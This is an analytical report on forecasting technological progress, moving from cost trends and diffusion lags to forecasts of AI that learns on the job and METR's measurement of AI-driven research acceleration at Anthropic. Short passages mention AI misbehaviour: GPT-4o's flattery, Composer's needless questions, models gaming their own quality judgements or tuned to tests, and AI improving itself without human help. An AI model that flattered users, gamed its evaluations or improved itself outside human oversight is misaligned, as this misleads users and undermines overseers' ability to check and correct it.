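A change of trend is harder to handle than noise, because the error formula assumes a constant μ. Suppose the logarithm of a product's cost has been falling by 0.3 a year and the decline slows to 0.2, with σ still at 0.2. After k years at the new rate, the average yearly change has a standard error of 0.2/√k. Even if the forecaster knew the old trend exactly, the slowdown of 0.1 would take 16 years to reach two standard errors. By then, a forecast based on the old trend would put the cost too low by a factor of about five.

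A forecaster may do better by breaking a technology's cost into its parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. They expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Similarly, AI has sped up coding much more than software releases.

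A cost trend can also change because production growth slows. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, compared phases of growth within the same technologies. Between the early phase and the phase of accelerating growth, the cost saving from each doubling of production rose in 35 of 49 comparisons, but the yearly fall in cost sped up in only 25 of 51. When growth later became steady, the yearly fall sped up in only 6 of 19. Once growth slows, each doubling takes longer, so the yearly saving can shrink even if the saving from each doubling rises.

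Moore's and Wright's laws give different forecasts for solar electricity in 2050. Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, with plausible limits on how much solar power the world will install, it is $12 to $15.

*The structure of technological learning* (2026) notes that nuclear reactors have become more expensive with experience, and that nobody can reliably estimate a learning rate for a very new technology. According to Farmer and Lafond, experts' cost forecasts for American reactors were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cautions that any formula for a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology itself changes substantially.

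### Sudden jumps

Technological progress that is steady on average over the long run can still consist of pauses and jumps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance. Of the 63 episodes of substantial advance, 49 lasted a single year.

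The researchers also tried to predict when such advances would happen, this time for 204 capabilities. They began with four facts about each capability's history, then added 20 about the market, such as competition between manufacturers. The extra facts made the predictions worse in 15 of 19 test years.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for much larger jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the previous trend, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. A moderate discontinuity equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and a large one at least 100. AI Impacts calculates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend.

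*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Many of the 88 came from the same events or depended on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. The paper counts only ten events that clearly caused a large discontinuity.

AI Impacts found large discontinuities in 15 of the 38 trends it studied, or 39%. That share does not measure how common jumps are, because AI Impacts mostly studied cases that people had suggested for looking abrupt. It offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover Magazine. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at a separate set of 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. Its estimate of four in 50, or 8%, rests on a guess that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, and it says even 8% might be too high.

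Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. If a technology improves by 0.1% a year, a sudden doubling puts it 693 years ahead of trend. If it improves by 40% a year, the same doubling puts it two years ahead, and a 100-year jump would require a roughly 400-trillion-fold improvement. A fast-moving technology could therefore disrupt an industry without meeting AI Impacts' definition.

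### How long countries take to adopt a technology

People may take decades to start using a technology after its invention. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones sooner. This average includes poor countries and very old inventions, so it is a bad estimate of how soon a rich country will adopt a new product today.

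The researchers infer the lag from how use grew instead of relying on a recorded date of first use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) explains that the growth curves of different countries have nearly the same shape, but some lie further to the right or lower down. If one country's curve for telephones matches another's but reaches each point 20 years later, its adoption lag is 20 years longer. If its curve is also lower after allowing for the delay, the country uses the technology less intensively. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the curves share a shape.

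A later study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, extends the method to 31 technologies, including digital and renewable energy technologies, in 139 countries. It finds that lags average 41 years and have become shorter. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that differences in how much countries use a technology narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

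In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that the gap between rich and poor countries in how long they take to adopt new technologies has narrowed, but the gap in long-run use has widened. Across the 31 technologies they studied, developing economies used a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones.

How much people use a technology is also harder to extrapolate. Forecasters often assume an S-shaped logistic curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. This curve suits the share of households with a telephone, which cannot exceed 100%, but the number of calls has no such ceiling. Comin and colleagues found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when measured by how much people use them. The same distinction applies to generative AI, which many American workers use for only a small part of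 their working hours.

### Applying the record to AI software

Frequent updates do not make a trend much easier to forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the estimate of the trend, μ, depends only on the first and last costs and the time between them. A year of data from a coding assistant updated every five hours has up to 1,750 steps, which would help a forecaster measure the noise but would provide only one year of evidence about the trend. Data series on AI abilities, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete, are also short for estimating a trend. When five years of data are used to forecast ten years ahead, uncertainty about the trend accounts for two thirds of the expected squared error.

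The choice between the two laws also matters for software that learns from use. If every update improves a product by the same percentage, as in the calculation for Cursor, progress continues at the same rate every year. Wright's law suggests that progress slows if updates count as experience. Suppose faults fall by 20% each time the total number of updates doubles. The first year's 1,750 updates would be nearly 11 doublings and cut faults by about 91%, while the same number in the second year would be only one more doubling and cut the remaining faults by 20%. Nobody has tested either pattern on such a product, and updates may be the wrong measure of experience.

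AI is also hard to measure in a fixed unit. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same today as in 1980, but Cursor makes the tasks in its benchmark harder over time.

None of the technologies in these studies improved itself in use. Engineers use computers to design better chips, so the hardware data include some feedback, but a chip does not get better after someone buys it. Nagy and colleagues mention evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so assuming a constant μ can underestimate progress. A forecast from past progress would be too low if what software learned made further learning easier, and too high if the easy improvements came first, but these records cannot show which is more likely.

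They also don't forecast how fast institutions respond, because most of them measure cost, technical performance or the use of a technology. Forecasting a regulator's delay would require a separate dated series of comparable cases. Researchers could start with the European Commission's 20 preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act. For each one, they could record when the harmful feature appeared, when the Commission opened the case and when the company changed its product. They could then calculate the average delay and how much it varies, though many of the cases still have no final date.

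## Forecasts of AI that learns on the job

People who forecast AI that learns its work the way an employee does rely on arguments about how the learning would work, a few years of test results and their own judgement, because cost trends for solar panels and transistors are little help in predicting such a product. Their predicted dates range from 2026 to the late 2030s.

### One model in many jobs

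An accountant who spends six months learning to handle a difficult client can pass on only part of that knowledge to colleagues, whereas copies of an AI model might be able to share everything they learn. If a thousand copies did the accounts at a thousand firms, and the developer could combine what they learned, every copy would gain from the experience of all the others.

In June 2025, Patel argued that a model that could learn online would, in effect, learn every job in the economy at once. He thought it might then quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without any further advance in algorithms. In his account the model improves by doing ordinary work, whereas in most accounts of an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems.

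The more copies of a model are at work, the sooner one of them is likely to encounter a rare problem. Suppose an accountant encounters a certain tax problem on one working day in 1,000, or about once in four years. If 1,000 copies of a model do the same work, there is a 63% chance that at least one encounters it on any given day, and a 99% chance within a working week.

Patel concluded from his own experience that models could not yet learn like this. He had spent over 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and he rated the results five out of ten. A model began to make good suggestions after he corrected a few paragraphs of an essay, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He compares writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

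In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel kept the idea of shared learning but argued that it would arrive gradually. He described a design suggested by the researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents do different jobs and a central model absorbs their lessons in batches. He expected developers to release a partial version in 2026 and thought that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also expected rivals to work out how the first version worked and copy it, as they had with earlier advances.

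He also expected diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would learn a great deal, and the next 1,000 would learn less. In the tax example, a million copies would find the problem only a few days sooner than 1,000 would. But for a problem that comes up on one working day in a million, the same increase would cut the average wait from about four years to about a day. The value of extra copies therefore depends on how much of a job consists of very rare problems, and Patel doubts that consultancy has enough of them to keep a million copies learning.

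His point about rivals is a good reason to doubt that one company would get far ahead, but a weaker reason to expect slow economic change, since several companies with the same ability would probably spread it faster than one.

### AI 2027's daily updates

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI that learns on the job developing gradually at first and then rapidly. By early 2027 in the scenario, the leading company trains its model almost continuously and deploys new weights every day. AI then speeds up the company's research, which produces a more efficient learning method. By the end of that year, people refer to all the copies of the model as a single collective.

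Cursor was already updating its coding model more often than that in 2025 and 2026, and its published gains were around 2%. The scenario's short update intervals have therefore turned out to be easier to achieve than large improvements from each update.

Replying to Patel's December essay, Kokotajlo argued that many copies of a model, learning collectively, could make up for inefficient learning. Suppose a person needs six months to learn a job and the model needs 1,000 times as much experience. With 20,000 copies at work, the collective would gather that experience in nine days, though training on it would take longer. Kokotajlo noted that this only works for jobs that many copies can practise at once, which excludes fighting wars, for example.

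### Merging lessons from different workplaces

The programmer who wanted all times stored in UTC taught an assistant something that was true only of one project. A developer who combines lessons from thousands of firms has to separate such local facts from general skills. Unlike ByteDance's Monolith, a language model has no separate weights for each user, but a developer could keep local facts in notes or in a small adapter for each customer.

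Local facts kept this way do not help anyone else, which limits the gain from sharing. Patel himself thinks most jobs need a lot of local knowledge. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved judging whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory would cost more than it saved. An AI that learned quickly by itself would not need those separate processes, but much of what it learned in one laboratory would be useless in another.

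Combining lessons also makes mistakes harder to trace. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that models with several learning systems can become very hard to control because nobody knows which part went wrong. He said Google's Hope design probably just makes a model forget a little less. Google had not tested whether Hope could pick up new skills in real settings. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more optimistic, saying the solution was only "three or four or five" big papers away.

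### Learning from unreliable feedback

A model that learns on the job needs a way to tell whether it did the job well. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to Patel's June essay, suggested that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks reinforcement learning could work similarly, but that current models learn less from each example than people do, and that their judgement of their own work becomes less reliable when they are trained to score highly on it.

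The second weakness has already caused problems, such as Composer's needless questions and GPT-4o's flattery. Shared learning would make such errors more serious, because a bad habit learned from one group of users would spread to all users.

Greenblatt regards both weaknesses as matters of degree and says that models are improving. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to use 10²⁷, about 3,300 times as much. A model that learned as efficiently as a new employee, with the same amount of computing, would therefore not stay at an employee's level for long and would soon be vastly better than any human. For this reason, he expects AI to take over AI research before it can learn from as few examples as the best human learners.

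### Whether firms would share their data

The shared-learning argument assumes that firms will let a developer train on their work. A firm would gain from everyone else's lessons but would also give its own to competitors. A law firm might not mind teaching an assistant to format contracts, but it would hardly want rivals to learn how it negotiates.

Competition law could also restrict sharing what an AI learns between firms, as it restricted RealPage's use of landlords' private data. A shared assistant that learned one retailer's pricing and applied it at another could raise the same problem. Still, many programmers already let Cursor train on their sessions. No one knows how many firms would agree to this for more sensitive work.

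Large employers may not need to pool data with other firms. A company with 10,000 copies at work would encounter the one-in-1,000 tax problem about ten times a day, while a firm with five copies would wait most of a year to see it once. If firms refused to pool their data, shared learning would still happen inside large organisations and would favour them over small ones.

### Whether memory files are enough

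Some researchers think that notes already provide most of the benefit. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said in February 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had changed his mind. When he gave it a complex project, it looked through his earlier ones and might find that a dataset had needed an extra preparation step two months before. A colleague would remember that kind of detail, and the model could find it without any change to its weights. A developer could also copy a useful note to every user's assistant, which would be a crude form of shared learning that people can read and correct.

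Patel objects that a summary leaves things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes undid an improvement he had worked hard to find with it, because its summary of the session omitted the reason for the change. Anthropic's newer method of rereading logs in idle time might prevent this particular mistake, but it would help less with knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as a video editor's sense of what an audience enjoys. The Berkeley experiments on notes and weights also support his objection.

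Learning on the job may also matter less than Patel thinks. Greenblatt wrote in June 2025 that something other than a lack of such learning held models back on most useful tasks, and that they could not match a software engineer given three hours. Models have since become much better at long tasks, which weakens his objection for software. Local knowledge is now a larger part of what they lack.

### Dated forecasts and how they have fared

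| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade to fix the weaknesses of AI agents, including this one |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | December 2025 | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 |

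Patel and Kokotajlo give different dates, but their forecasts for 2028 are similar. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. Kokotajlo thought this roughly matched the "superhuman coder" he expected in early 2028. They disagree about what happens next. Kokotajlo thinks such a coder would speed up research so much that an advance that feels like it belongs in 2032 would come later in 2028. Patel finds it implausible that models that cannot learn as children do would discover how to do so.

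Douglas's forecast is hard to score because he did not define "satisfying". Patel's test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. Nobody had publicly shown anything like that by early December 2026. If better notes count, Douglas was partly right, but the model weights in Anthropic's own products were still fixed in November. Patel's forecast of a partial version in 2026, with years of work to follow, fits the evidence better.

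A 2026 survey of AI safety researchers asked whether AI agents that learn continually would be widespread within three years. Five of the seven respondents put the probability below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. One respondent gave 40%, but would have given 65% if the question had counted working prototypes kept out of general use by cost or security problems.

Seven people are far too few to establish what researchers think. They were not chosen at random, and even if they had been, the share of all such researchers with forecasts below 50% could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The organisers called it a low-effort survey. Some respondents read the definition as requiring changes to the weights, so they may have been forecasting something different from the others. The survey is better evidence of disagreement than of pessimism, because the answers to each of its three forecasting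 questions were spread over 70 percentage points.

### Extending METR's time horizons

Forecasters who want something firmer than opinion often start with METR's time horizons. METR gives models a set of tasks and records how long skilled people take over the same ones. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a simple forecast is

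h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the horizon today, t is the number of days ahead and d is the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated d at 196 days using models since 2019 and at 89 days using models since 2024. The choice makes an enormous difference to a model that starts with a horizon of one hour.

| Models used | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
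|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours | 13 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours | 294 hours, or about seven working weeks |

Neither period is obviously the right one to use. Recent models are built more like the next ones will be, but there are fewer of them, and a short record gives a poor estimate of any trend. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. A separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, fitted the data best. It showed a one-off jump, followed by growth two to three times as steep as before. Other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

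Errors in timing the human workers matter much less. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR had underestimated the time people need for every task by half, all the horizons would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate itself could be biased if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

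Long horizons are also hard to confirm. In May 2026 METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so the faster forecast in the table exceeds the measurable range within a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

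Test tasks may differ from real work as well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real-world tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply. He attributes the gap to the tests, which favour tasks with a clear right answer because a computer can score them.

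Naam's criticism is especially important for on-the-job learning because a test task comes with everything the model needs to know, while a real one may depend on what a colleague said last month. A model could have a time horizon of several weeks on METR's tasks and still be a poor replacement for someone who knows the firm. But Naam's comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, where an outside study found much faster progress.

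### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is equivalent to 18 to 34 months of progress at the old rate in one year.

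METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025, and included models that Anthropic had not released. METR also held about 15 interviews and saw data on computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the unreleased models explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 given earlier in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5.

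The confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judges that the true figure is around two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

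The index also contains only well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to long tasks than Epoch's does. If so, Anthropic's index measures the skills that matter most for AI research but would overstate general progress.

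METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but calls this very uncertain. On that estimate, progress without AI would have been roughly 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. Employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Those answers came from informal polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Writing code 12 times faster would also speed up research by less than 12 times, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

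Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to verify, in a statement reported by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR showed its independence in a second publication from the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also thought Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic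 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Faster new versions and learning in use

METR measured how quickly Anthropic produces better models, not whether a model improves once a customer has it. If development doubled in speed, a firm that replaces its assistant twice a year would get a bigger improvement each time, but each new model would still start with no information about the firm beyond the old model's written notes. Faster replacement also leaves less time to benefit from what a model has learned in its weights, as with Composer's change of starting model.

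Faster development could still bring learning on the job sooner, which is Kokotajlo's main argument. In December 2025 he suggested that AI might compress the remaining 5 to 15 years of research on continual learning into one to three. That would require research to go five times as fast. At METR's figure of 1.9 times, the same work would take two and a half to eight years. This estimate assumes that the speed-up on well-specified tasks carries over to an open research problem, which METR did not test.

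The acceleration might also grow. METR saw no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would stop it within 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the study and is not confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz extrapolates from one year at one company and concludes that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

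### The records of expert panels and AI 2027

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys large groups of experts, gets much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. Its superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, said 2047. Both dates assume AGI arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI could pass Patel's video-editor test long before it met that standard.

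These panels have a record of underestimating AI progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute has since said its median expert still seems to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks.

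*AI 2027*, by contrast, has overestimated the pace of progress. When Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025, they estimated that measured progress had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the events it predicts for the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. Kokotajlo had already moved his median forecast for an intelligence explosion to 2028 within months of publication.

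Results from 2026 are mixed. Mowshowitz says that a doubling of research speed puts Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Naam's data from OpenAI show real-world task length well behind it. Both could be correct, because they compare different companies on different measures. Overall, the panels' forecasts of test scores have been too slow and *AI 2027*'s forecasts somewhat too fast. This is only a weak reason to expect a pace between the two, because none of their forecasts of learning on the job has come due yet.

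The panels' economic forecasts are similarly cautious. In 2025 the institute's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. The share was 6.3% in spring 2026, so it would have to nearly triple in about four years.

### Disagreements about capability and about diffusion

Patel and Kokotajlo disagree about when AI will be able to learn like a person, but both expect it to spread quickly once it can. Results from laboratories could settle the disagreement within a few years, for instance if a model improved steadily at an unfamiliar job for six months by learning from ordinary comments on its work.

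Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI adoption is slow because AI lacks certain abilities or because organisations move slowly. This is a dispute about diffusion, and no laboratory result can resolve it, because the answer depends on what firms do once the ability exists.

Some forecasts depend on both what AI can do and how quickly employers adopt it. The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, appearing with Douglas on Patel's podcast, said he expected white-collar work to be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped, because developers could cheaply collect data on each task. Patel estimates that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. They disagree about capability, specifically whether AI trained on separate tasks could do a whole job. Bricken's five-year limit also assumes that employers would reorganise in time.

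Data on working hours would help distinguish between these explanations. If an AI passed the video-editor test in 2028 but the share of hours in which people used AI or handed work over to it still rose slowly, AI's lack of ability could no longer be the main explanation for the delay.
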